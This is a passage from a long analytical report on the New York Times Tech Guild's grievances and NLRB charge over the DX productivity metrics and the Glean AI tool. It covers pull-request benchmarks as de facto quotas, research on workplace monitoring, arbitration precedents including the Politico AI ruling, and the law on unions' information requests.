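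The benchmark's yearly rise can by itself produce a gap like the one in Harnett's example. The weighted median in Reock's report rose from 1.42 to 1.94 over four quarters, so an engineer who kept working at the old median pace would be 27 percent below the new one. Pull requests nearly doubled in size over the same period. Reock attributes this partly to wordy AI-written code and considers it a warning sign for later maintenance.

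### When a benchmark works as a quota

A quota sets an amount of work for a period and a consequence for missing it, while a benchmark on a dashboard sets only the amount and the period. Citing the benchmark in a disciplinary meeting seems to add the consequence, because an engineer who hears it there will reasonably conclude that raising their count is the way out of trouble.

DX's published advice supports the union. In its description of the Core 4, DX accepts pull requests per engineer as a useful signal if the company balances the count with other measures, sets no targets or rewards for it, and introduces it in a way that prevents abuse. If Harnett's account is accurate, the Times in effect broke the condition against targets and rewards, even if no manager announced a target. Noda told Beck that the benchmarks "aren't law" and compared them to the reference ranges on a blood test,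 which a patient needs a doctor to interpret.

An employer could answer that a quota is a rule set in advance for everyone, while a figure cited afterward about one person is only evidence. A manager might have started with missed deadlines and complaints from colleagues, then checked whether the count fit. The engineer would then have been in trouble for the deadlines. To judge whether the count served as a quota or as evidence, it would help to know whether the Times left alone other engineers with equally low counts and whether it disciplined anyone whose count was fine, but neither fact is public.

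Engineers who hear that a colleague's pull-request count came up in a disciplinary meeting may start to watch their own, whatever management intended. If managers regularly cite the benchmark, as the Tech Guild says, Harnett's phrase "de facto quota" is fair in that practical sense.

An industry benchmark would also be an odd quota. However well the organizations in the comparison perform, about half will fall below the median, and about three-quarters will fall below the 75th percentile, which DX recommends as a goal. The quota would rise whenever other companies merged more pull requests, even if no one at the Times had decided to raise it.

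### What engineers do when the number matters

The easiest way to raise the count is to split the same code into more pull requests. If an engineer who merges one pull request a week splits each change into two, the count doubles, and the engineer goes from 25 percent below a standard of 1.33 a week to 50 percent above it. Colleagues then have two reviews to do instead of one.

Engineers sometimes have good reason to split a change. LinkedIn's guide to developer productivity describes an engineer who responds to pressure by submitting one overlong change as three smaller ones, "making everybody happier." Smaller changes are easier to review, test and undo, and Reock treats the recent growth in the size of changes as a problem. But LinkedIn objects that the count doesn't show when to stop splitting, so the same engineer might later split a change that belongs together.

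Engineers can also respond in other ways that are harder to defend, such as avoiding difficult problems, putting off reviews of colleagues' code or spending less time helping a new hire, since none of that work adds to their own count. Datadog, which sells monitoring software for computer systems, warns that developers may favor work that appears on a dashboard over less visible work that helps everyone. It says its own engineering leaders never use measurements to evaluate individuals. Such behavior by developers is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Noda told Beck that the law is "100% true," and Beck replied that besides making the number misleading, people make the system worse in order to produce it.

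Few studies have measured this in software teams. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of a company that ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests. Throughput rose 2.09-fold, while spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. A target can therefore raise the count a lot, but the count doesn't measure whether customers got twice as much useful software. The paper describes reports of outright gaming as anecdotal. The union's claim about behavior is plausible, but nobody has established how large the harm is.

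### Counting tokens

Harnett also objected to measuring how often employees use AI and how many tokens (the billing units for AI text) they consume. He told Sato that such measures pressure people to do more with AI and reward things other than good work. "It's going to distract [you] from actually doing a good job," he said.

Some companies have gone much further than the union alleges the Times did. Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A Meta employee built a leaderboard on which colleagues competed to use the most AI tokens. It came down after journalists reported on it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that the leaderboard's top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

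The best evidence on what these totals mean comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who matched five weeks of token records with the commits of 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10 percent. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those near the top of the range for token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those near the bottom. Differences in recorded work, role and team explained 38 percent of the variation between engineers.

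The rest isn't necessarily waste. In a separate survey at the company, nearly nine in ten assessments of AI agents by technical staff mentioned tasks other than writing code, such as research and planning, which commits don't capture. The researchers conclude that token totals show how much work someone does through AI agents but not its value, and recommend using them at most to track resources.

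Rewarding token use may also be inefficient. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) instructed some AI agents to use as many tokens as possible and others to get correct results at the lowest cost. The agents told to minimize cost spent far less and solved slightly more tasks. In both the simulations and records of real developers' sessions, success first rose as interactions got longer, then leveled off or fell. But the simulated agents were following an explicit order, and employees who know that a manager checks their usage may respond less literally.

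DX's Reock warns that token counts show how work is changing but not whether the results are better. Yet on its page about assessing individuals, DX lists AI use as an optional part of the score and recommends that organizations with an official AI mandate consider including it. The union has not said publicly that the Times disciplined anyone for using too little AI or set a token target, so this part of the complaint is a warning about incentives.

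### Does monitoring improve performance?

Research on electronic monitoring in general offers little support for the idea that people work harder when they know someone is watching, which a company might give as a reason to use even crude counts. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but did find that it raises stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 estimates from 70 samples of workers and found that, on average, monitoring made no difference to performance, while stress was slightly higher and job satisfaction slightly lower.

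These are small average effects across very different workplaces, and many of the studies concern closer surveillance than counting pull requests. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a review of the research, mentions cameras and recordings of calls and chats. Engineers already create pull requests as part of their work, and their colleagues can see them. The average Times engineer may find DX much less oppressive than a call-center worker finds having calls recorded.

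The effects of monitoring also depend on how employers do it, and here the research fits the union's account better. Monitoring tends to harm job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish, according to Ethical Systems. An earlier version of the meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers' attitudes were more positive where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. It also found no gain in performance from monitoring without an explicit purpose. Harnett says the Times departed from the purpose it had announced for DX.

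DX's advice to hide individual scores from developers conflicts with the research on attitudes, which points toward openness. An employer that keeps the scores secret may get more accurate numbers, but it will find them hard to use in a disciplinary meeting, because the engineer is bound to ask where they came from.

### The case for keeping the count

Managers still have reason to look at pull-request counts over a full year, even though one bad month is meaningless. By the same arithmetic, an engineer who truly works at the standard rate has only about a 2 percent chance of finishing a year at least 25 percent below it. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for such a gap, and a manager who never asked about it would be neglecting the job. The engineer might be stuck on unclear requirements, waiting for reviews or struggling with the work, and an early conversation would help in each case.

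How strongly a low count suggests a real problem also depends on how common real problems are. Suppose 90 of 100 engineers work at the standard rate and 10 work at half of it. Under the random model above, about nine of the slow engineers would fall at least 25 percent below the standard over twelve weeks, but so would about 17 of the others, so most of the people a manager picked out would be doing fine. Over 26 weeks, the group would include nearly all ten slow engineers but still about seven of the others. Even a correct count shows only that someone merges fewer pull requests, which may be because they review everyone else's code.

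Managers' unaided judgment isn't a safe alternative. A manager who relies on memory may favor people who speak up in meetings or whose work resembles the manager's own, and the engineer has no record with which to dispute the assessment. Flournoy and colleagues cite research in which managers and developers disagreed about what counts as successful work, with managers tending to look at long-term outcomes and developers at activity. A shared record could reveal that a manager's impression was careless, which might help a quiet engineer whose record is strong. But Flournoy and colleagues also cite evidence that people may apply metrics differently depending on a worker's visible identity, so adding a number doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

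The employer's argument is strongest if the count is one input among several. Forsgren and colleagues object to using activity measures in isolation, but their framework allows a pull-request count alongside other evidence. For assessing individuals, DX also suggests counting code reviews, incidents handled, support tickets, documents written and job interviews conducted, and it tells managers to treat the metrics as "a signal, not a conclusion." A manager who followed that advice, compared the engineer with people in similar roles and then asked for an explanation would be acting reasonably.

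Harnett's example contains only the pull-request count and the benchmark. That may be all the managers cited, or just the part that engineers found most offensive and remembered. The disciplinary notices would show whether managers relied on anything else, how many weeks the count covered and which companies they used for comparison.

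## The grievances: whether the contract was broken

An arbitrator could believe everything Harnett says about DX and Glean and still rule for the Times. To win a grievance, the union has to show that managers did something the contract forbids or skipped a step it requires. The exact wording therefore matters, but no public copy of the 2025–2028 contract appears to exist. The Times Tech Guild links to it on a page for members, and outsiders know its terms only from descriptions by the union and reporters.

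### What is known about the contract

The union believes the use of the two tools violates several parts of the contract. Sato lists protections around privacy and monitoring, job descriptions, and requirements to notify employees and bargain with them. The contract appears to address each subject, but the list doesn't show how strictly. A monitoring clause might forbid managers from judging staff by software data, or it might only commit the company to obeying the law.

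Job descriptions are the least obvious item, and the union hasn't publicly explained their relevance. It is probably arguing that requiring a certain number of pull requests adds a duty that no engineer's job description contains. In the NewsGuild of New York press release, Harnett compared the practice to "setting an arbitrary story quota for journalists."

The contract's "process and transparency protections" for performance reviews could also help the union, particularly if managers must tell people in advance how they will be judged. But the NewsGuild of New York gave no details about them when it announced the deal.

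Only the AI clause is public in something close to its original wording. According to the national NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, the contract creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence," which must meet twice a year if the Guild asks. On that description, management has to discuss AI but doesn't have to reach agreement or wait for a meeting before introducing a tool. The word "generative" may narrow the clause further, because it covers Glean's assistant, which writes answers, but not a tally of merged pull requests.

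The union could have called two or three of these meetings before it filed the grievances, but neither side has said whether any took place. If managers used one to explain how they planned to use DX, the Times would have a partial answer to the complaint about notice. The union's case would be stronger if managers said at a meeting that DX would measure only the company as a whole.

Some members already thought the first contract left AI rules unfinished. Jeff Sisson, Kait Hoehne and Emma Brennan-Wydra, who ran together for the unit's three offices, listed "AI governance" in their *Grassroots Platform* as something to fight for in the second contract, in 2028. A campaign platform doesn't show what the first contract means. But if that contract's AI clause provides only for discussion, it makes sense that the union is relying on clauses about privacy, job descriptions and notice instead.

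### What the union must prove

The union's case has four parts, and the Times has publicly challenged only one of them, in general terms.

| The union must show that | Public support | Likely objection | Has the Times made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract restricts monitoring or requires notice of it | The union's description of the clauses | The clauses are narrow, and management may measure performance | No |
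| The restriction covers tools like DX and Glean | The union's view that both are being used for surveillance | One is productivity software and the other a search engine | No |
| Managers used the tools in a way the contract restricts | Harnett's account of disciplinary meetings | The union misdescribes what managers did | Only by disputing the grievances' "characterizations" |
| The Times owed notice and didn't give it | The union's statement that the company failed to notify it | The company announced DX to staff, or the union complained too late | No |

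The Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), a separate local of the same national union, has published the contract it negotiated for journalists at Politico. That contract deals with most of the same subjects and gives an idea of how these arguments might go, although it doesn't show what the Times agreed to.

Politico keeps the right "to establish performance metrics," to run performance evaluations and to change its technology, except where the agreement limits them. Most American labor contracts have such a management-rights clause. If the Times has one, it can argue that a pull-request count is a performance metric like any other. The union would reply that a specific rule on monitoring overrides a general statement of management's powers, and arbitrators usually resolve such conflicts that way.

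The union may have a harder time showing that the two tools count as monitoring under the contract. The Tech Guild needs a broader clause than the one in the Politico agreement, which bars the company from using information from video cameras or similar security systems, "including electronic surveillance," to evaluate job performance. That rule belongs to a passage on safety and theft, and the same article lets the company inspect work files and emails and warns employees not to expect privacy on its systems. Under that wording, pull-request records from GitHub would probably count as work files, and Politico could use them.

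The union may find it easier to prove what managers did, at least with DX. Politico must give the union a copy of every written disciplinary action. The Tech Guild may have a similar right, and its comments on the style of recent notices suggest that it has seen some of them. If those notices contain pull-request figures, the Times will struggle to deny that managers used those figures. Stewards and the engineers themselves can also testify about what managers said. A Glean search leaves no trace that an employee can see, so the union would probably need the company's records to prove that a manager ran one.

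A union can sometimes build a case without such records. In September 2026 an arbitrator found that Oxford University Press had broken its first contract with another NewsGuild unit by laying off 13 people just over two weeks after the unit ratified it. The publisher had refused to answer information requests, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *OUP USA Guild's Arbitration Win*, so the union built its case from interviews with laid-off and current employees. Interviews may reveal less about monitoring, because an engineer may never learn that a manager looked them up in Glean.

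### Whether the Times gave notice

According to Harnett, the Times announced DX to its staff. That might satisfy a duty to notify employees, but not a duty to notify the union. The press release accuses the company of neglecting the duty to the union. The union can also argue that the announcement covered only company-wide measurement, not benchmarks for individuals.

Arbitrators can read notice clauses narrowly. Bloomberg Law summarized a December 2025 ruling on Transdev Services, which had created an auxiliary supervisor position without telling the union first. The contract required ten days' notice of bulletins or memoranda about new policies or procedures. The arbitrator, Richard Horn, held that a new position was neither a policy nor a procedure, so the company owed no notice. The Times could similarly argue that a manager who mentions a statistic in a meeting hasn't adopted a policy.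 That argument would be convincing if one manager did it once, but less so if several began citing the same benchmark within a few months.

Under its union agreement, Politico must give the union 20 business days' notice before a new policy, work rule or "standard" takes effect, and may not discipline anyone under it until then. With a similar clause, the Tech Guild wouldn't need to prove surveillance. It could accept that the Times may collect whatever data it likes and argue only that the benchmark had become a standard for individuals without notice.

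The Times may also argue that the union waited too long. At Politico, the union must file a grievance within 15 business days of when it or the employee knew of the event. Under a similar deadline, the Times could cite Harnett's statement to Sato that the data had become more personal over the "last few months." The union could point to the most recent disciplinary meetings, since arbitrators often treat repeated conduct as a series of separate violations. The Politico agreement also allows the union to file a new grievance on a similar issue after missing the deadline on an earlier one, so a late filing wouldn't necessarily end the dispute.

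### How arbitration works

The Politico agreement provides for two rounds of meetings, each with a written answer from the company, before the union can demand arbitration. The parties keep a standing panel of five arbitrators. If they don't agree on one, they take turns striking names until one remains. They split the cost, and American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision.

A complaint on behalf of a whole unit can skip the first round of meetings. If both sides used all the time the Politico agreement allows, they would choose an arbitrator about 14 weeks after the union filed. On that schedule, the Times grievances would have reached that point around the start of September 2026. But parties often agree to extend deadlines, and a hearing and written decision can take many more months.

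An arbitrator starts with the words of the contract. If they are clear, they normally settle the matter, even when the other side's position is reasonable. Bloomberg Law reported such a case from Chicago, where a database analyst wanted extra pay for doing part of a higher-ranked job. The union argued that he had taken on enough of that job to qualify for it, but the arbitrator, Jeffrey Winton, found the contract's conditions for the pay clear and ruled for the employer.

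If a clause has two reasonable readings, the arbitrator looks for what the parties meant by it, usually in the rest of the contract, how they have applied the clause, and what they said and proposed while negotiating it. The Tech Guild's contract is too new to have much past practice, so the records of more than two years of bargaining could be decisive. If the union proposed a ban on using software data in discipline and gave it up to get a deal, the Times can say that the union now wants an arbitrator to award what it failed to negotiate. If managers promised during bargaining that such data would never affect individuals, the union can hold them to it.

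The Politico agreement forbids the arbitrator to add, remove or change terms, and such limits are common. The union's argument that pull-request counts are a poor measure of engineers' work therefore won't win these grievances by itself. A company can adopt a bad metric without breaking its contract. The quality of the metric matters much more once managers use it to discipline someone.

### Just cause and the burden of proof

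The union has to prove its case in a dispute about what a contract means, while the employer has to prove that it had just cause in a dispute about discipline. The two grievances seem to be about the contract's meaning, since the union describes them as complaints about the treatment of the whole unit and mentions no particular person's punishment. But an engineer warned partly on the basis of DX figures could file a separate grievance with the union's help, and the Times would then have to justify the warning.

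Proving that the engineer merged few pull requests wouldn't be enough. Many arbitrators use some version of seven questions that the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty set out in the 1960s: Did the employee have fair warning? Was the rule reasonable? Did the employer investigate before acting? Was the investigation fair? Was there real proof? Did the employer treat others the same way? Did the penalty fit the offense?

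The single comparison in Harnett's example would do badly on several of these. An engineer who believed that DX measured the company as a whole had no fair warning. A manager who didn't ask what the engineer had been working on hardly investigated. If the figure covered only a month, the union could also argue that the gap might be bad luck.

An arbitrator can reject a firing on procedural grounds even when the employee did something wrong. Bloomberg Law describes a case at ATI Ladish Forging, where a worker knowingly submitted false time records. The company ended his apprenticeship and demoted him, then fired him about six weeks later for the same misconduct, having learned nothing new. The arbitrator, Cary Morgen, found no just cause for the firing because the company had punished him twice.

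The Times would have a good answer if the pull-request count was only a small part of its case, because an arbitrator who thought the number worthless could still uphold a warning on the other evidence. Just cause also applies to discipline, which may not include a critical performance review or an informal talk about productivity. At Politico, new employees can't invoke it during their first six months. After that, discipline usually begins with a verbal warning that the company records in writing, followed by a written warning, then a final warning or suspension, and then dismissal. If the Times uses similar steps, it might later cite an early warning based on DX to justify harsher discipline.

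### The Politico ruling

The closest precedent comes from Politico and E&E News, whose journalists are represented by the PEN Guild. Their contract lets the company adopt new AI technology. But if the technology will "materially and substantively" affect the journalists' duties, Politico must give the union at least 60 days' notice and, if asked, bargain in good faith over the effects on staff, though not over whether to adopt the technology. If the two sides don't agree in time, the company may go ahead with its final proposal. The contract also requires human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards when AI assists in newsgathering.

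The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate policy reports that drew on its journalists' work. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention.

Politico argued that the journalists' contract didn't apply to the tools because its technology and business staff had developed them. That account comes from *AI in Court*, an article by Boston DSA, a socialist group that sided with the workers. The article also cites a Wired report that Politico's AI had used the phrase "criminal migrants" and failed to recognize that the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade.

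The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, he found that Politico had broken the contract in two ways, by failing to give the 60 days' notice and by using the technology without human oversight. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports his finding that Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and left factual errors uncorrected. He also found that the Report-Builder had produced 500-word reports that cited journalists' bylined articles and contained "glaring errors," and that no editor had reviewed them. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output."

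The decision doesn't appear to be public, so these details come from the winning side. But Politico didn't dispute the result. Its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would follow through on it, and that Politico did not plan on "being left behind," according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

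The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, as the union announced in the NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The withdrawal came from this settlement, although the ruling had put the union in a strong position to negotiate it.

### How far the ruling helps the Tech Guild

The Tech Guild can take some encouragement from the ruling on notice. The arbitrator enforced an AI clause against products that were already in use, and Politico couldn't avoid the clause by pointing out which department had built them. That defense would be even weaker at the Times, where the complaint comes from the technology staff and concerns how managers treat them.

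But the PEN Guild had a clause that named AI, set a 60-day notice period and required bargaining. The only known AI clause in the Tech Guild's contract sets up a discussion committee. Unless the contract's other notice requirements are equally firm, the Times can easily argue that the Politico case is different. Arbitrators don't have to follow each other's decisions anyway, even when two contracts use the same words.

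The finding on human oversight helps even less. It concerned AI that published journalism without an editor, with errors that readers could see. In the meetings Harnett describes, a human manager read out the figures, and the main question is whether the manager had the right to use them. If managers did let Glean write disciplinary notices, the cases would be more alike, but a rule about newsgathering wouldn't cover the notices either.

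The PEN Guild might struggle to win the Tech Guild's case even under its own contract. Politico has expressly kept the right to set performance metrics and inspect work files. It must give notice of AI only if the technology substantially affects what employees do, and the company could argue that DX changes how managers assess engineers while leaving their duties the same. The Tech Guild would answer that a quota does change the job, because people start to work toward the number. That argument is reasonable, but the Politico arbitrator didn't have to consider it.

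Other cases may be more useful on the question of advance notice. Unions at several McClatchy newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, have filed grievances over an AI tool that repackages reporters' stories. They allege that the company broke contract terms requiring such notice for major technology, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. These cases also concern published work, so they would not settle the question of monitoring.

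### What an arbitrator could order

Labor arbitrators generally try to undo the harm from a violation and seldom punish the employer. If the Times broke a rule against monitoring, an arbitrator could order managers to stop using individual DX figures in discipline, and could cancel warnings that relied on them. The company could probably keep the software and hide the individual results.

The usual remedy for someone who has lost a job is reinstatement with back pay. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered The Washington Post to reinstate Karen Attiah, an opinion writer, with back pay. The newspaper had fired her over social media posts after the killing of Charlie Kirk, and the arbitrator found that it lacked sufficient cause, Williams (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The Tech Guild hasn't said publicly that anyone lost a job because of DX or Glean, so a clean disciplinary record may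 be the most that affected engineers could expect.

The union could gain little by winning on notice alone. An arbitrator might order the Times to notify the union properly and bargain. Managers could then resume the same practice if the contract lets them act without agreement, as Politico's does after 60 days. The union would gain time and information, and the company might decide the benchmark wasn't worth the trouble. But only a clause that restricts the monitoring itself could force the Times to stop.

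Arbitrators sometimes rule only that an employer broke the contract and leave the parties to work out a remedy. That happened at Politico, and in the Oxford University Press case the two sides were still discussing a remedy when the union's lawyer described the award. Arbitration can also be slow. The Politico ruling came about fifteen months after the first grievances, and the talks on a remedy had yet to begin. At that pace, the Tech Guild would get a decision in August 2027, and its contract is due to expire the following year.

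## The federal charge: what the employer must tell the union about AI

To win its grievances, the union needs facts that are mostly in the Times's systems, such as which managers could see individual results in DX and what they typed into Glean. An arbitrator may not be able to get those facts. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts that in a 1970s dispute over aptitude tests at the utility Detroit Edison, the union asked the arbitrator to make the company hand over its documents, and he declined because he thought he lacked the authority. That union went to the National Labor Relations Board, as the NewsGuild of New York has done.

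### Where the duty comes from

The National Labor Relations Board and the courts derived the employer's duty to share information from two provisions of the National Labor Relations Act, which does not mention information requests. Section 8(a)(5) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with its employees' union. Section 8(d) defines bargaining as meeting at reasonable times and conferring in good faith about wages, hours and other terms of employment, including questions that come up under an existing contract.

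The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956) began with a union's request for a raise of ten cents an hour. The company said a raise of more than two and a half cents would put it out of business, but refused to let an accountant examine its books. Justice Black wrote for the majority that bargaining in good faith requires honest claims, and that a company that keeps saying it can't afford a raise without trying to prove it may be bargaining in bad faith. He did not give unions an automatic right to see the books, because each case "must turn upon its particular facts." Justice Frankfurter, who dissented in part, thought the Board should have considered the whole course of the negotiations rather than one refusal.

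*Truitt* was about negotiating a raise. The Tech Guild already has a contract and wants to enforce it, so *Acme Industrial* (1967) is closer to its situation. Workers at an Acme plant noticed machinery leaving the building. Their contract restricted subcontracting and gave some of them the right to follow equipment to a new site. The foremen said the company had not broken the contract and therefore did not have to answer questions. The union filed 11 grievances and asked for information about the machines, but Acme refused to provide it.

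A federal appeals court held that only an arbitrator could deal with the matter. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the Board had only acted on the probability that the information was relevant and would be useful to the union, and had not interpreted the contract. The Court compared this to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must show the other its evidence. Without the information, the Court said, a union might pay for an arbitration only to learn that the machines had been scrapped.

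The Times therefore can't avoid the union's questions just because the contract sends disputes to arbitration. But a ruling for the union wouldn't guarantee that the answers help its case. The Court stressed that Acme's answers might show the grievances to be groundless, and the Times's answers about DX and Glean might do the same.

### What counts as relevant

Information is relevant if it would probably help the union represent workers, whether in bargaining or in enforcing a contract. The union doesn't need to have filed a grievance. In *Western Massachusetts Electric Company v. National Labor Relations Board*, a federal appeals court upheld a Board order even though no grievance was pending. The Board had reasoned that a union may need information to decide whether to file one, or to prepare for later contract talks. Another appeals court, in a case about Teachers College at Columbia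 University, called the threshold for relevance "low" and held that a union doesn't have to point to a particular controversy. A later opinion quotes that passage alongside *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* (1979), a U.S. Supreme Court decision that is less favorable to unions.

Information about the wages, hours and working conditions of the employees a union represents is presumptively relevant, so the union doesn't have to explain why it wants it. Rosas (2026), in *WP Company LLC, d/b/a The Washington Post*, a decision by one of the Board's administrative law judges, gives payroll records and the method for calculating bonuses as examples. To withhold such information, the employer has to prove that it is irrelevant or give an adequate reason for not supplying it. For other information, such as instructions to supervisors, the union has to show why it is relevant.

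### Productivity scores at Qwest

The ruling that most resembles the Times dispute is the NLRB's *Qwest Corporation* (2026), issued on 11 February. It concerned technicians in Seattle who install and repair telephone and internet lines. An application called Tech2Go sent them to jobs and tracked their progress. Another program, Link2Success, measured their productivity, and the company disciplined technicians with low scores. Two branches of the Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent union, asked for information to use in the grievances that followed.

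One branch asked for the handbook that told supervisors how to use Link2Success. The Board ordered Qwest to supply the sections on how management judged a technician's performance, because the union needed them to defend people with low scores. It did not order Qwest to supply the rest.

The other branch wanted documents showing that the scores allowed for the time it takes to park downtown. Managers replied that the time credited for each job was a yearly average that already included parking and traffic, and that no document broke the figure down. A judge ruled against Qwest on this point, but the Board reversed her because the company had proved that the documents didn't exist.

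The same branch asked for a list of the times in July 2021 when Tech2Go had stopped working, since outages might have lowered a technician's score. Qwest listed two dates, but the union official who made the request said he had run into trouble on eight more. A manager testified that he had told the official the company had no other records, but the official did not recall hearing it. The Board sent this part of the case back for a judge to decide whom to believe.

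If the Times has told its managers in writing which DX benchmark to use, or when to bring up a pull-request count with an engineer, Qwest strongly suggests that it must share those instructions. If it has written nothing down, the union would get only a statement saying so, but that could still be useful. Harnett complains that the counts don't account for the difficulty of the work, much as the technicians' union suspected that the scores didn't account for parking. If the Times admits it has no document on how its counts account for difficulty, the union could quote that admission to an arbitrator.

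### The five things the union asked for

The letters to the Times are not public, but the NewsGuild of New York's summary of them covers past, current, planned and contemplated uses of AI, as well as AI's effects on staff. The union has a much stronger claim to some of this information than to the rest.

The union can most easily justify asking about current uses of AI, at least where managers apply it to the Tech Guild's own members. How an employer evaluates and disciplines people is a basic working condition, so the Board would presume that the information is relevant. The pending grievances are another reason to consider it relevant. But a request about all AI at the company would also cover advertising sales, translation and other uses. Where AI doesn't affect the unit's work, the union would have to explain its interest. It has a better explanation than most unions would, because its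 members build the company's websites and apps and may well build or maintain the AI features too.

Disclosure of past use is nearly as easy to justify, because the grievances concern what managers have allegedly already done. The union needs to know when the Times began to apply DX to individuals, and that date would also help an arbitrator decide whether the union complained in time. The case for disclosure gets weaker the further back the request goes. For example, a pilot project that the company abandoned before it had a contract with the Tech Guild has little to do with whether it breached that contract.

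Information about AI's impact on employees and workflow is plainly relevant, but the Times might not have any. If it has studied how AI affects staffing or workloads, the union has a strong claim to the results. If it has not, Qwest suggests that it can say so, and the union might get a short reply and no documents.

Planned use is relevant when the plan would change how members work or how managers assess them. The Board's reasoning in the Western Massachusetts case supports this, because a union can't prepare for negotiations without knowing what management plans. The contract's AI committee also needs this information, because it can do very little if management describes a tool only after installing it.

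The request for information about contemplated uses of AI is the hardest part to defend, because it could cover even a manager wondering aloud whether Glean could draft performance reviews. The Times could reasonably object that it can't catalogue every idea its employees have had, that most of those ideas will never be carried out, and that some are commercially sensitive. This part of the request would be easier to defend if the union limited it to proposals that had been budgeted, tested or discussed with a vendor.

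The union's requests may also be too narrow. If its letters asked only about AI, the Times could answer every question truthfully and still leave out DX's pull-request count, which doesn't use AI. The union could fix this with a new request that names DX, individual performance data and discipline, and it may already have done so.

### What the Times may withhold

Even relevant information can be confidential, and *Detroit Edison* is the leading case on when an employer may protect it. Ten employees applied for six instrument technician openings. None scored high enough on the company's aptitude tests, so the company hired people from outside their unit. The union filed a grievance and asked for the tests, the answer sheets and each applicant's score. The company offered to give the test papers to a psychologist of the union's choice, and to release the scores of anyone who consented. The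 union refused both offers.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the company. It held that a union's "bare assertion" that it needs information doesn't oblige the employer to supply all of it in the form requested. The company had promised applicants that their scores would stay private, and it presented evidence that earlier disclosures had led to low scorers being harassed, and that some had quit. Asking the applicants for consent would have been only a small burden on the union.

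The Postal Service made a similar argument when a union asked for 22 employees' aptitude scores. The Board ruled against the Postal Service, according to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the case. The court found that the employees had a legitimate expectation of privacy even though a written notice had warned them of possible disclosure, as the law firm Hinshaw's *Employer need not Disclose Result of Psychological Aptitude Tests to Union* explains.

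This could matter if the Tech Guild asks for every engineer's DX results to see whether managers took no action against others with equally low counts. Some engineers would not want their union representatives, who are also their colleagues, to see those figures. The Times could offer the data without names, or with each person's consent. But its case for secrecy would be weaker than Detroit Edison's. Colleagues can already see pull requests, and a company that quotes someone's count in a disciplinary meeting would have little basis for withholding that person's figures from the union. Privacy also would not justify withholding general facts, such as which tools the company uses.

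An employer also has to raise confidentiality promptly and negotiate over it. The employer failed to do this in the NLRB's *Gretna Racing, LLC, d/b/a Magic City Casino* (2026), the Florida case about surveillance video. Two housekeepers received formal warnings over their conduct at a staff meeting in September 2023. Human resources managers watched a video of the meeting and described it to the union, which asked to see it. In October a manager first mentioned a confidentiality agreement and the union asked her to send one, but she did not send it until the following February. In between, the casino refused to show the union the video, saying that it had not used it to decide on the discipline and that the recording had no sound.

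The Board rejected those reasons on 7 May 2026. It also rejected the confidentiality defense, holding that the casino had raised it too late. The casino also argued that the dispute no longer mattered because the warnings had since lapsed under the contract, but the Board said that it judges a violation by the facts at the time of the request and that the grievance was still pending. It ordered the casino to let the union watch the video.

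The Times might make the casino's main argument, saying that managers disciplined an engineer for missed deadlines and that the DX figures played no part. Under the Board's reasoning, that explanation would not justify withholding the figures from the union, which may want them to test whether it is true.

Two other rulings from 2026 protect certain kinds of documents. In a case against the waste company Stericycle, which Bloomberg Law reported on 2 June, a majority of the Board kept its rule that one side generally can't use an information request to get the other's notes from bargaining sessions. The rule creates practical problems, according to the dissent. If the grievances depend on bargaining history, the Tech Guild would have to rely on written proposals, witnesses and its own notes.

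The Board also ruled that employers do not have to disclose documents covered by attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *NLRB Privilege Ruling Could Shift Fights Over Info Requests*, published on 25 September. Experts told Law360 that the decision could lead to more litigation over privilege and change how employers approach arbitration. A lawyer's memo on whether the Tech Guild's contract permits individual benchmarks would likely be protected. The settings in DX would not be, because they are facts about how the company runs its software, not legal advice.

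A union can also give up its right to information, and a NewsGuild local may have done so at The Washington Post. In 2022, the local asked for salary data linked to employees' names. Rosas held that the data were presumptively relevant, but found that the union had waived its right to them. Under a 1989 agreement, the newspaper supplied the data without names. The union had proposed contract language on named data in 2014 and 2022, discussed it with management and then signed contracts without it.

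Board law requires a waiver to be clear and unmistakable, and the Tech Guild's AI committee clause does not appear to meet that standard. The clause requires meetings about AI but does not limit the union's questions to those meetings. The Times would have a better argument for waiver if the union had proposed a broader right to information about AI during its two and a half years of bargaining and then dropped it. The Times has not argued waiver so far, and its public promise to answer the request would be hard to reconcile with a claim that it owes no answer.

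### Is eight weeks a refusal?

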